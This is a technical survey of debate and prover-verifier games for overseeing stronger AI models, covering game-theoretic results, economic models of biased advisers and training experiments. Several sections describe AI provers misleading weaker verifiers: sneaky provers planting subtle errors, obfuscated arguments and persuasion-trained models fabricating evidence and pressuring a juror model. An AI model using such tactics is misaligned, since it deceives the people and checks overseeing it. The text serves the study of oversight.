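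The limit on sensitivity excludes many important claims. A program is correct only if every part is, so a simple argument that checks each part in turn is as sensitive as possible. Alice would need overlapping evidence, such as several tests for each part. The robust tasks that Chen and colleagues handle with a single prover are similarly restricted, and Li and colleagues show that such robustness implies low sensitivity. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests using computer-checkable proofs for mathematical sub-claims and debate for those that rest on uncertain evidence.

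### What the guarantees mean for training

The four kinds of debate differ in what honest provers must be able to do and in how much the theorems then guarantee.

| Source | What honest play requires | What the theorem guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | unlimited computing power | the honest side wins on every question |
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues | an argument short enough to write out in full | the honest side is favored on every question |
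| *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* | a stable argument, and a Bob adapted to this Alice | Alice is right about most questions if she leads |
| Li and colleagues | a stable argument, and about ρᵈ debates | honesty is a dominant strategy on every question |

In prover-estimator debate, the strategy Bob needs to defeat a dishonest Alice depends on her strategy. Whenever training changes Alice, Bob has to adapt before her rewards are much evidence of her honesty. Until he does, she can be rewarded for lies that his probabilities don't yet account for. A developer would therefore need something like the nested training loops that a leading verifier requires, with Alice in the outer loop.

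With a dominant strategy, the order of updates matters much less. An honest Alice who has a stable argument wins against every Bob, including one who is out of date or badly trained. Bob's random checks also work against every Alice, so he doesn't have to predict what she will do. He could do better in a single debate if he knew which paper was bad, but over many debates random checks already bring his chance of winning close to 1. Li and colleagues say that training for this kind of equilibrium is much more stable and tractable in practice, but they offer no experiment to support this.

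A guarantee that holds for each question also covers rare questions, which a prover has little incentive to get right when her reward is an average. In the protocol by Li and colleagues, the prover gains nothing by lying on any question for which she has a stable argument.

The difference in reward can still be very small. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, a lying Alice may win 63 out of 64 debates, while an honest one wins all 64. It would take dozens of training debates for the lying Alice to lose once. If Bob instead picked sub-claims at random, in an argument where a single error can be hidden among 99 sub-claims at every step, he could expect to win only one debate in 970,299.

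### When the provers have to learn what the judge accepts

A theorem about the best strategy doesn't show that provers will learn it, though opposite rewards help them do so. A player's regret is the difference between the reward it received and what the best fixed strategy would have received. When two players with opposite rewards keep their average regret close to zero, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) uses this result to find equilibria in debates that have too many possible arguments to list. But the method assumes that the answer at equilibrium is correct, and the provers never have to learn what convinces the judge.

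Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study provers who have to learn the judge's rule. They argue that an AI system's advantage over people probably comes more from what it has learned than from raw computing power. In each round of their model, one prover, the Proposer, answers a new question and defends the answer, while the other, the Responder, argues against it. The provers know a set of rules that includes the judge's, but not which one the judge uses. They see the judge's verdict but never the true label. Under each possible rule, the correct answer is the one that a Proposer can defend against every response.

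One of their examples repeats a single yes-or-no question every round. The Proposer has two possible arguments. With the sound argument, the judge gives the correct answer whatever the Responder says, but with the other, the judge adopts the Responder's answer. The Proposer has no information about which answer is correct or which argument is sound, so it starts with a random answer and argument and changes them only when it loses.

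Suppose both provers minimize their worst-case losses. The Responder's worst case is a Proposer that always uses the sound argument for the correct answer, because the Responder then loses every round whatever it does. By this standard, always agreeing with the Proposer is as good as any other strategy. A quarter of the time, the Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the unsound argument. If the Responder always agrees, this Proposer wins every round and has no reason to change. In 1,000 rounds, the provers therefore give at least 250 wrong answers on average, while the Proposer loses no more than 1.5 rounds on average.

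Lechner and colleagues solve this by counting only the losses the Responder could have avoided as its regret. A Responder that always argues for the opposite answer has no regret, and the expected number of mistakes falls to at most 1.5.

In another example, even provers that minimize their worst-case regret can be wrong in half of all rounds, while cooperating provers make at most one mistake. The example mixes one question that the judge always answers correctly with many others on which the Proposer will lose half the time whatever it does. The objective depends only on the worst case, which is already a loss in half the rounds, and guessing on the easy question doesn't make that any worse. A Proposer that also tried to do well on easy questions would learn the answer after one verdict.

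Lechner and colleagues suggest that training cooperating provers may be a promising alternative. For such provers, they define a *debate learning dimension*, which equals the number of mistakes that the best deterministic pair can be forced to make. But these provers try to minimize mistakes measured against true labels they are never shown, and a developer can't directly reward them for making fewer such mistakes. If the developer instead rewards both provers for a favorable verdict, they gain by misleading the judge together. Debate gives provers opposite rewards to prevent this.

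Lechner and colleagues' last results concern a judge who is sometimes wrong. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each answer, a good algorithm's error rate eventually approaches the share of wrong labels. In debate, the error rate can be much higher than the share of wrong verdicts. For every dimension d, they construct a set of judging rules for which k wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to k × d, however the provers learn. If d is 10 and the judge is wrong in 1% of rounds, the provers may be wrong in about 10% of them, and they can't find out which ones because they never see the true labels.

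## What economics says about advisers with a stake

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied advisers who know more than a decision maker and have a stake in the decision. Their models usually assume that both sides reason perfectly, so communication breaks down because of the incentives, not because the verifier is weak. How much the adviser reveals depends on how far its interests differ from the decision maker's, whether it can lie, and how the decision affects its payoff.

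### Advice that nobody can check

Economists call communication *cheap talk* when messages cost nothing, nobody can check them and the adviser can say anything. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what such messages can convey. Suppose that a program's quality m is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The prover knows m and the verifier has to give the program a grade y. Their losses are:

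L_v = (y − m)²

L_p = (y − m − b)²

The verifier's payoff is highest when the grade matches the program's quality, and the prover's is highest when the grade exceeds the quality by b, the bias. With b = 0.1, the verifier can't just use the prover's exact reports as grades. If it did, a prover whose program was worth 0.5 would report 0.6. The verifier would learn to subtract 0.1, the prover would then add another 0.1, and the exact reports would lose their meaning.

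Vaguer messages can still work. Suppose the prover says "weak" if the quality is below some cutoff c and "good" if it is above. The verifier's best grade is the middle of each range, which is c/2 after "weak" and (1 + c)/2 after "good". A prover whose program is exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between the two words, so its ideal grade, c + b, has to be halfway between these grades:

c + b = c/2 + ¼, so c = ½ − 2b

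With b = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3 and the grades are 0.15 and 0.65. A prover whose program is worth 0.25 does best with a grade of 0.35. It reports that the program is weak, because 0.15 is closer to 0.35 than 0.65 is.

Crawford and Sobel show that in every equilibrium, the adviser reveals only which interval contains the truth. In this example, N intervals are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

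| Bias b | Largest possible number of messages | Verifier's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.083 |

A single message conveys no information, so the verifier gains nothing by listening when the bias b is 0.25 or more. Every smaller bias also has an equilibrium with no information, similar to the silent equilibrium in the simultaneous game.

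The vagueness hurts the prover too. Its average loss is the verifier's loss plus b², or 0.041 when b = 0.1. With this loss function, the prover would do better if it could go first and commit to reporting the exact quality, which would reduce its loss to 0.01.

A prover rewarded for every "yes" gains most when every program gets the highest possible grade. As in the booking example, its unverifiable messages carry no information, so the verifier needs something it can check.

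### Claims that can be checked

In a *disclosure* game, the adviser can withhold evidence but can't forge it. Suppose each program has a whole-number test score from 0 to 10, with every score equally likely. The prover can show or withhold the score, and its goal is to make the verifier's estimate as high as possible.

If the verifier assumed that missing sheets had an average score of 5, provers with a 6 or more would show theirs. The missing sheets would then have scores from 0 to 5, which average 2.5, so provers with a 3 or more would also do better by showing theirs. This continues until only provers with a 0 gain nothing by showing theirs. A skeptical verifier, which treats a missing sheet as having the worst possible score, therefore learns every score, even though the prover would like to hide most of them.

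The argument depends on the prover seeing its score before deciding whether to reveal it. Provers with good scores then have a reason to reveal them. If all provers had committed in advance to staying silent, they could not do so.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines when skepticism is enough and when the decision maker needs competing advisers. Competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker is strategically sophisticated and knows both the relevant variables and what the adviser wants. In the example, the verifier has to know that a score sheet exists. Suppose half of the programs have never been tested, and the verifier can't tell which. When a prover stays silent, the verifier's best estimate of the score is about 4.1, so provers can hide scores from 0 to 4 among the untested programs.

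A rival adviser can make up for a verifier's naivety. Suppose the verifier always takes a missing sheet to mean a 5, but a second prover also has the sheet and wants the estimate to be low. The first prover shows every score above 5 and the second shows every score below 5, so the verifier is always right. In a separate paper on competing advisers, Gentzkow and Kamenica explain that this requires some adviser to want the truth known, whatever the truth is. Two provers that both want a high estimate don't meet this condition. Milgrom and Roberts warn that competition alone is generally not enough for an unsophisticated decision maker.

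Debate gives the provers opposite rewards, but the second prover must also have the evidence. In an obfuscated argument, that prover is rewarded for revealing the error but can't find it.

Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, treats cheap talk and disclosure as two ends of a range. Between them, an adviser can lie but faces a penalty for it.

### Choosing what to find out

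An adviser that chooses what to investigate can mislead without lying or hiding anything. In the main example in *Bayesian Persuasion*, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible and a judge wants just verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides in advance which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, and must by law report the results in full.

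Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. After a perfect investigation, the judge would convict only the guilty 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the prosecutor does best with an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it implicates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. An implicated defendant has exactly a 50% chance of being guilty, so the judge convicts all 60. The judge knows how and why the prosecutor designed the investigation, but convicting is still a best response to the evidence.

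The judge gets 70% of verdicts right, which is no better than acquitting everyone without evidence, so the prosecutor gets all the benefit of the investigation.

A leading prover with a logarithmic loss would do better to stay silent here, for a loss of −log 0.3, or about 1.20. The investigation would give the prover an infinite loss, because it makes the judge certain that 40 of the 100 defendants are innocent. When the judge only gives a verdict, this certainty doesn't hurt the prosecutor, since the judge would have acquitted those 40 people anyway.

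The judge can do better by committing to a stricter standard of proof before the prosecutor designs the investigation. The prosecutor then implicates all the guilty defendants and as many innocent ones as the standard allows.

| Probability of guilt needed to convict | Defendants convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 30% |
| 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 90% | 33% | 97% |
| 100% | 30% | 100% |

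A stricter standard helps only if the judge's commitment is credible, as with any verifier that leads.

The first row illustrates another of Kamenica and Gentzkow's results, that closer alignment can reduce communication. A judge who shares more of the prosecutor's preference for convictions will convict at a 30% chance of guilt. The prosecutor then wins every case without an investigation and has no reason to provide evidence. In the cheap-talk example, closer alignment increased communication.

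A prover could use the same method on programs. Suppose it chooses the test suite, and the verifier insists on seeing every result. If the suite never includes back-to-back bookings, all the correct programs pass, and so do those with only the 10:00 bug. If a large enough share of the passing programs is correct, a rational verifier accepts them all, even if it knows what the suite leaves out.

### Paying for the truth

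The verifier can also pay the prover according to how accurate its report is. Azar and Micali (2012), in *Rational proofs*, do this with a *proper scoring rule*, a payment formula under which advisers maximize their expected pay by reporting what they believe. Such rules were developed to get truthful forecasts from experts. *Scoring Rules*, a text on forecasting, notes that there are infinitely many. The logarithmic loss that trains the verifier in Anil and colleagues' game is a proper scoring rule.

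Suppose the verifier wants to know f, the fraction of all permitted booking lists on which a program fails. The prover knows f and sends a number p. The verifier draws one list at random, runs the program on it and counts the rooms itself. Let o be 1 if the program fails on that list and 0 if it doesn't. With a version of the Brier score, the verifier pays:

pay = 1 − (o − p)²

Averaged over the random choice of list, this comes to:

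expected pay = 1 − f(1 − f) − (p − f)²

Only the last term depends on the prover's message, and it is zero when p = f. If the program fails on 20% of the lists, reporting the true rate earns the prover 0.84 on average. Claiming that the program never fails earns 0.80, and claiming that it fails half the time earns 0.75.

The verifier checks a single list, which tells it very little about f, and relies on the prover's self-interest for the rest. This works only if the verifier can draw a random case from the population the claim is about and correctly determine its outcome. If the verifier's own method of counting rooms contains the 10:00 mistake, the prover earns most by predicting the mistaken counts.

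Azar and Micali prove that a single message of this kind is enough for every problem in #P, the class of problems where the task is to count solutions. The prover sends only the answer.

The incentive to tell the truth can be extremely weak. If the program fails on one list in a thousand, a prover that claims it never fails loses only a millionth of the maximum payment on average. *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs* (Chen, McCauley and Singh) measures this weakness with a *utility gap*. A gap of u means that the protocol still works with provers that ignore a loss of 1/u, so a smaller gap means a stronger incentive. A perfectly rational prover responds to any difference in expected pay, but a network in training may not learn from a difference of one millionth when rewards are noisy.

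The payment must also outweigh anything else the prover could gain. Suppose the program fails on 20% of the lists, and the prover earns an extra 0.1 if it reports no failures and someone then uses the program. The prover then earns 0.90 by lying, compared with 0.84 for telling the truth.

Some payment schemes use a second prover to make lies expensive. In an example from Chen, McCauley and Singh, the question is whether the points of a network can be colored with three colors so that no two linked points have the same color. One prover, Merlin, either says no such coloring exists, which earns him $1, or sends a coloring. A second prover, Megan, inspects the coloring. If she approves it, he gets $2 and she gets $1. If she names a link whose two ends have the same color, the verifier checks that link. If she is right, she gets $2 and Merlin loses $1. If she is wrong, she loses $1 and Merlin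 gets $2.

Megan does best to report every faulty coloring and approve every valid one. Merlin can foresee this, so he sends a valid coloring if there is one and otherwise admits that there isn't. The verifier checks at most one link, however large the network is. This works only if the two provers don't share their earnings, because an invalid coloring that Megan approves would bring them $3 together, while an honest "no" brings only Merlin's $1.

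### When checking costs something

These schemes assume that the verifier checks the provers' work. If checking takes effort and the verifier cares about its own payoff, it may have reason to stop checking when the provers are honest. This is called the *verifier's dilemma*, and much of the research on it concerns blockchains, shared ledgers on which strangers earn money for checking each other's computations.

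Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, state the dilemma as a theorem. Suppose that verifiers can report only "success" or "fail", that checking always costs something and that honest work always passes. Then no payment rule produces an equilibrium in which the prover and the verifier are both always honest. If the prover is always honest, every check ends in "success", so the verifier can report "success" without checking and collect the same payment while saving the cost of the check.

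Even with a bounded reward for catching cheats, a verifier has no incentive to check when cheating is rare enough. Suppose each check lowers the verifier's reward by 1, and catching a cheat adds 20 more than approving the work would. Checking is then worthwhile only when more than 5% of the work is dishonest. Below that rate, the verifier does best to approve everything without checking.

In a *mixed* equilibrium, both sides choose at random. *opML* (2024) derives one for machine-learning computations on a blockchain. With the figures above, the prover would cheat 5% of the time. If it gains 4 from a cheat that goes unnoticed and loses 16 from one that the verifier catches, the verifier checks 20% of the time, and 4% of all work is dishonest but approved. Doubling the prover's penalty in this equilibrium lets the verifier check less often but does not reduce cheating, because the rate of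 cheating depends on the verifier's cost and reward.

One remedy is to plant harmless flags in the work and reward verifiers for finding them. In the system by Zhao and colleagues, provers train a neural network in many stages, and verifiers repeat a random selection of them. In some stages, the prover plants a *flag* by using one of two alternative sets of random numbers. The prover commits in advance to a sealed record of where the flags are. The verifier earns a reward for each flag it identifies and pays a larger penalty for naming the wrong kind, so guessing is unprofitable. The rewards make checking profitable even if nobody cheats. If a quarter of the stages contain flags, the reward for finding one must be more than nine times the cost of repeating a stage.

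Other proposals use several checkers. *How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) describes a system in which anyone on the network can challenge a prover's solution, and the outcome determines penalties and rewards. *It Takes Two* (2024) uses *peer prediction*, which pays verifiers according to how their reports compare with one another. The paper points out that under one existing mechanism of this type, a verifier that reverses all its reports gets the best possible payoff.

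A neural network isn't trained to save effort unless its reward penalizes computation, but it can still lose the ability to check claims. If every claim in the training data is true, a verifier that always answers "yes" has the lowest possible loss, so nothing in the reward preserves its ability to check. Programs with deliberately inserted bugs can serve the same purpose as flags, because the verifier is still rewarded for checking after the prover has become honest.

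### Where trained networks differ

The economic results about payoffs apply quite directly to trained networks, because a developer writes the reward as a formula and can calculate whether it favors silence, partial evidence or full disclosure. It is much less safe to assume that the networks reason like the people in the economic models.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained language models to play a prosecutor in cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The data set contains 1,221 cases from 1674 to 1913, each with a fixed list of evidence. Another language model, whose weights stayed fixed, played a juror and reported a probability of conviction after each of three turns. The prosecutor's reward was the total increase in that probability, plus a small bonus for using the correct format.

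In the harder version, the juror started with a 10% belief that the defendant was guilty. Before training, the smaller of the two main prosecutor models raised this belief by 49 percentage points on average. After 100 training steps, the increase was 86 points, to about 96%. No prosecutor could do this to the rational judge in *Bayesian Persuasion*, whose average belief would stay at 10% if 10% of the defendants were really guilty.

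The rules limited the prosecutor to the listed evidence, as in a disclosure game, but nothing stopped it from inventing more. It made up about one claim per game before training and more than six afterwards. A juror that understood the prosecutor's incentives would have treated claims it couldn't check as cheap talk. The model that played the juror could pick out fabrications when Wei and colleagues used it to audit the arguments, so its failure as a juror was at least partly a lack of skepticism.

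Honest methods could work too. Across 8,800 games, logical argument was associated with larger shifts in belief, but so were fabrication and pressuring the juror to change its mind, and the reward did not depend on the method.

Economic models also tend to assume that advisers know what is true. Wei and colleagues tested this by asking the prosecutor models whether claims they had fabricated were accurate. Models from later in training accepted more of the same false claims as true than earlier ones did. They also made more mistakes when asked in the middle of the trial than when asked separately. So some of the fabrications were probably errors rather than deliberate lies. A proper scoring rule might not correct such errors, because it gives an adviser a reason to report its beliefs, whether or not they are true.

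A skeptical verifier also has to know the prover's goal. The developer knows the training reward, but the behavior it produces can carry over to situations where that reward no longer applies. The trained prosecutors also invented more facts when they played a house seller or a nutritionist, roles they had not been trained in.

Wei and colleagues also tried to discourage lying by subtracting reward when a model fabricated information or used other misaligned tactics. They got the best balance between honesty and persuasiveness when they combined this penalty with instructions about acceptable tactics and a small amount of training on honest examples. Training the models to recognize fabrications did not reliably make them more honest.

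## Experiments that compare games with small networks and code checkers

A rational verifier in an economic model knows which claims to distrust, but a neural network has to learn this. Anil and colleagues tested whether networks can learn it, using two tasks small enough that the researchers could see what the networks had learned.

### One bit and one plus sign

The binary erasure channel experiment used small networks in place of the proof's adjustable probabilities. The prover, again rewarded whenever the verifier answered 1, could send the certificate for its bit or one of 14 blanks. The verifier soon learned to answer 0 when it received the certificate for 0. After about 400 training steps, it answered 1 only when it received the certificate for 1, as the theory predicts.

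Nobody can forge a certificate in that task. In *FindThePlus*, the other task, the verifier had to learn what to check. Each image was a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue pixels containing one plus sign, three pixels wide, in either color. The prover saw the whole image and was rewarded when the verifier answered "blue". Its message was a list of 32 numbers with no agreed meaning. The verifier converted these numbers into positions for four small windows and saw only what was inside them. This let it recognize a plus sign, but it needed help to find one.

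The networks learned a sensible protocol. If the image contained a blue plus, the prover sent its coordinates, which placed a window over the plus, and the verifier accepted. If the plus was red, the prover sent the coordinates of the patch that looked most like a blue plus, and the verifier rejected it.

High accuracy during training would have been weak evidence that the verifier was checking anything. It might have relied on a *tell*, a habit of this particular prover that correlates with one answer. If the prover tended to send larger numbers for red images, for example, the verifier could be right every time without looking at the image. Anil and colleagues therefore attacked the frozen verifier, both by training the prover further and by optimizing individual messages. They did the same to verifiers that had trained with a fully collaborative prover, whose reward always matched the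 verifier's.

In each pair of figures, the first is recall and the second is precision.

| Task and attack | Verifier trained with a partly aligned prover | Verifier trained with a collaborative prover |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure channel, retrained prover | 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0, 0.0 |
| Erasure channel, optimized messages | 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0, 0.0 |
| FindThePlus, retrained prover | 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0, 0.0 |
| FindThePlus, optimized messages | 1.0, 0.99 | 1.0, 0.0 |

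Recall is the share of true claims that the verifier accepts. Anil and colleagues call the other figure both precision and specificity. The zeros fit specificity, which is the share of false claims that the verifier rejects, because the collaborative verifiers accepted every false claim once a prover tried to make one. The zeros can't be precision in the usual sense, which is the share of accepted claims that are true. Half of the claims were true, so even a verifier that accepted everything would have a precision of 0.5.

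The good results come from favorable conditions. In the erasure channel, training continued until the frozen verifier had perfect scores. In FindThePlus, the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training, and Anil and colleagues reported the best of four runs, at the point where the verifier did best against optimized messages. The experiment shows that training can produce a sound verifier, but not how often it does. A developer could also attack many versions of a verifier and keep the strongest, but would then need a new attack to measure its strength.

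The update schedule in FindThePlus also moved towards the order that the theory recommends, in which the verifier leads. The two networks began with one update each per step. When the verifier's accuracy stayed above 75% for 20 steps in a row, the prover got more updates, up to 15 per step, so late in training it adapted much faster than the verifier. According to Anil and colleagues, this kind of schedule speeds up the change from nearly robust protocols to fully robust ones.

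### Asking questions about graphs

The prover sends only one message in both of these tasks. Hammond and Adam-Day compared this one-message game with several others, including debate and their own NIP and MNIP, in which the verifier can ask questions.

The first experiment used graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if they are the same apart from the names of their points. The dataset had 10,000 pairs of graphs, half of them isomorphic, and each graph had 7 to 11 points.

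The verifier's weakness could be set precisely in this task because the networks passed information along the lines of a graph, one step per layer. One layer can distinguish points by how many neighbors they have, and two layers can also use how many neighbors those neighbors have. The verifier had two layers and the prover had five. Many of the non-isomorphic pairs look identical after two steps, so the verifier could not have learned to solve the task alone.

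Only nip improved the verifier's accuracy. In that game, the verifier can pick a random point in one graph and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. If the prover keeps finding similar points, the graphs are probably isomorphic. With this help, the verifier became nearly perfect at recognizing isomorphic pairs.

The failure of the one-message game is less informative than it looks, because messages in this experiment could name only a few points at a time. A complete list of matching points would prove that two graphs are isomorphic, and for ten points that list is short, but the prover couldn't send it all at once. Debate and mnip do allow questions, but Hammond and Adam-Day think the strategy was harder to learn with two provers.

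They also varied the size of the verifier. The prover helped most when the verifier was too weak to solve the task alone but strong enough to learn how to use the answers, as their definition of a prover-verifier game calls for. Accuracy also improved suddenly when the amount of data reached about 10,000 pairs.

### Checking programs

For a more realistic test, Hammond and Adam-Day used APPS, a collection of Python problems with human solutions and test cases. They took two solutions to each of 4,877 problems and had a language model insert a subtle bug into one of each pair. The verifier had to decide whether a program was correct. GPT-4o played the provers and the smaller GPT-4o-mini played the verifier, and each message could be up to 150 words long.

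Hammond and Adam-Day trained both models by *expert iteration* for eight rounds. In each round, the models played the game many times, and the researchers saved the transcripts, or *rollouts*, in which each model earned a reward. They then fine-tuned the original version of each model to imitate all of its rollouts saved so far.

Verifiers trained in any of the games were more accurate than a verifier trained alone. The improvement was largest for nip and mnip, at about 11%, and these two games also led to fewer wrong rejections of correct programs than the others. Some of the benefit did not depend on training, since the verifier was more accurate with nip than alone even before fine-tuning, on easy, medium and hard problems. The verifier's instructions also stated that half of the programs had a bug and that the prover would argue for acceptance regardless, so the verifier did not have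 to work out the prover's incentive.

Average accuracy can hide consistent errors on particular programs, so Hammond and Adam-Day ran the game ten times on each test program and counted the programs the verifier got wrong every time. Repeating the game and taking a majority vote can't remove these errors.

The verifier trained alone developed blind spots of this kind. By the end of training, it was nearly always right about some programs and nearly always wrong about others. In most of the games, the verifier always failed on far fewer programs, and mnip had the fewest such failures.

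This is a lenient version of the worst-case loss in their theory, because a program that the verifier misjudges 80% of the time has only an 11% chance of producing ten errors in a row. The test also used the provers from training, so unlike the attacks by Anil and colleagues, it doesn't show how well the verifier would perform against a prover trained further against it.

### Why the verifier rejected too much

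Both the lone verifier and the verifier in debate learned to reject far too many programs. Hammond and Adam-Day traced this to expert iteration, which kept only the transcripts in which the verifier was right.

If the verifier can't tell 100 correct programs from 100 faulty ones and accepts 20% of each, it is right about 20 correct programs and 80 faulty ones. Keeping only the transcripts with right verdicts therefore leaves 20 acceptances and 80 rejections, although half of the programs are correct. Fine-tuning on these transcripts doesn't correct the bias toward rejection. If the model also learns to favor the more common verdict a little more strongly each round, the bias grows.

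The reward did not cause the problem, since the verifier earned it for giving the true label, as the first condition in Hammond and Adam-Day's definition requires. But the training method used the true label only to decide which transcripts to keep, so the verifier never trained on the correct answer to any problem it had got wrong.

This also gave the prover an advantage. When a prover got a faulty program accepted, it earned a reward, and the transcript was added to its training data. The transcript was left out of the verifier's data because the verifier had made a mistake, so the verifier could not learn from the deception.

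Hammond and Adam-Day's remedy, *stabilized expert iteration*, replaces the verifier's verdict with the true label in some transcripts and keeps all the relabeled ones. The share of transcripts relabeled starts at 80% and falls steadily to zero during training. In the example above, the first round would then produce a nearly even split of 84 acceptances and 96 rejections. The verifier also trains on arguments that fooled it, now paired with the correct verdict.

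The change largely stopped the slide towards rejection. In every game, it reduced the number of programs on which the verifier always failed, and debate did particularly well. The lone verifier's average accuracy rose a lot, while the average accuracy of the verifiers in the games rose or fell only slightly. So part of the 11% lead for nip and mnip arose because the earlier training method had held the lone verifier back.

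Debate had an additional reason to produce rejections, because one of its provers always argued for them. That prover only has to claim that one line is wrong, while its opponent has to defend the whole program. A claimed bug is a good certificate if the verifier checks it, but these verifiers often didn't. In one debate from before training, the program had to choose N numbers so that the average of certain medians came within 1 of N. The attacking prover offered the numbers 4, 5, 3 and 6 as a case where this might fail for N = 4, and listed ten medians. Their average is 4.4, which is well within the limit, so the example actually supports the program. The verifier rejected it anyway. (The program may still have been faulty.)

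### Comparisons with newer models

Hammond and Adam-Day kept the models and data the same and changed only the game, so their results are reasonable evidence about how the games differ. The results are much weaker evidence about highly capable provers, because both models date from 2024 and eight rounds of imitation put limited pressure on a prover to find arguments that fool the verifier. In their conference slides, Hammond and Adam-Day say they still plan to test the effects of scale.

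Newer models can prove much more, but not reliably. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* tested ten recent models against formal verifiers, which are programs that check a proof by fixed rules. GPT-5.6-Sol passed an average of 62 out of 100 cases, but only 21 of the 40 that required several rounds of randomized questions. An analysis of those 40 found eight cases in which the model had the right method but still failed, for instance because it broke the rules of the exchange. A capable prover can therefore fail to get a true claim accepted even when the verifier is sound.

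Learned and prompted verifiers can also differ in how strict they are. In *Trust but Verify*, the verifier questioned a prover about its answers to graduate-level science questions, and the system reported only the answers that the verifier accepted without revision. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier, the system reported 77% of the answers, and 84.2% of those were correct. With GPT-5.4 as the prover and GPT-5.4-mini as the verifier, it reported only 43%, but 97.6% of those were correct. This stricter verifier also rejected or doubted many correct answers, since about 63% of the answers the system withheld were correct.

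*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), is the closest recent comparison of games on code. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. In *consultancy*, the proposer defended its solution alone. In their version of debate, a critic could agree or disagree with the solution before the judge decided. They measured performance with macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. The table also gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking.

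| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |

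The small differences for gpt-oss and the weaker Qwen pair could be chance. The gain for the stronger Qwen pair dropped to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarize the objections instead of checking them. With only five pairs, it is hard to tell whether debate helped because of the critic's advantage, the judge's checking, or the models' general ability.

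With debate, the judges in the three successful pairs endorsed wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. One likely reason they did not reject more correct solutions is that the critic was free to agree, whereas one of Hammond and Adam-Day's debaters had to attack every program. Further rounds of argument made almost no difference, since the judge reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time after only the opening statements.

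Elasky and colleagues didn't train any of these models on the game, so the critic got no reward for persuading the judge. The experiment therefore shows when a judge can use an honest objection, but not what critics would learn to say if their reward depended on the verdict.

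## Experiments on mathematical solutions with a trained verifier

In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained both the prover and the verifier on grade-school math word problems. The prover writes a solution that ends in a number, and the verifier gives the solution a score, called its *convincingness*. A program sets the true label by comparing the number with the known answer, so a solution that reaches the right number by faulty steps counts as correct.

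The prover and the verifier both came from the GPT-4 family, but the prover's initial training used roughly a thousand times as much computation as the verifier's, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). The researchers wanted to know whether training a prover to satisfy a small model also makes its solutions easier for people to check, a property they call *legibility*.

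### One round of training

In each round, the researchers train the verifier on a mixture of earlier solutions, half of them correct. They then train the prover against it, randomly assigning the prover a helpful or sneaky role for each problem, and add the new prover's solutions to the mixture. Both networks restart from their initial weights each round, so only the mixture carries over. The two networks train on different halves of the problems.

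For a correct and a wrong solution to the same problem, with scores V₁ and V₀, the verifier's loss is:

−log σ(V₁ − V₀), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

If the correct solution scores 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Only the difference matters, so the verifier learns to rank solutions, not to accept or reject them. (A small extra penalty keeps the scores near zero.)

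One network plays both provers. In the sneaky role, it is instructed to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer and not to point the flaw out. It isn't given the correct answer in either role.

Early sneaky solutions were crude. One from the first round calculated 45 plus 90 as 110, three hours as 150 minutes, and 150 minus 110 as 33. By round 3, a sneaky solution could reach the wrong answer through a single error. In one problem, two people share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a $50 gallon of paint covers 400. The sneaky solution divided 1,150 by 400, got 3.25 instead of 2.875, and rounded up to four gallons, so each person paid $100 instead of $75. Other solutions from the same round were still crude, including one that treated November as having 11 days.

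### Three rewards for the prover

Let v be the verifier's score, and let q be 1 if the solution fits the prover's role (correct for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and 0 if it doesn't. In these symbols, the theorem by Kirchner and colleagues about a leading verifier requires a reward r(v, q) with two properties:

- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all v₁ and v₂, so fitting the role comes first.
- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂, so convincingness comes second.

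The experiments tested three rewards. One is V, the raw score. Another is V′, the raw score minus the average score of the prover's current batch of solutions to the same problem.

*Correctness-gated convincingness* is V if the solution fits the role and −2 if it doesn't. The verifier never gave a score as low as −2.

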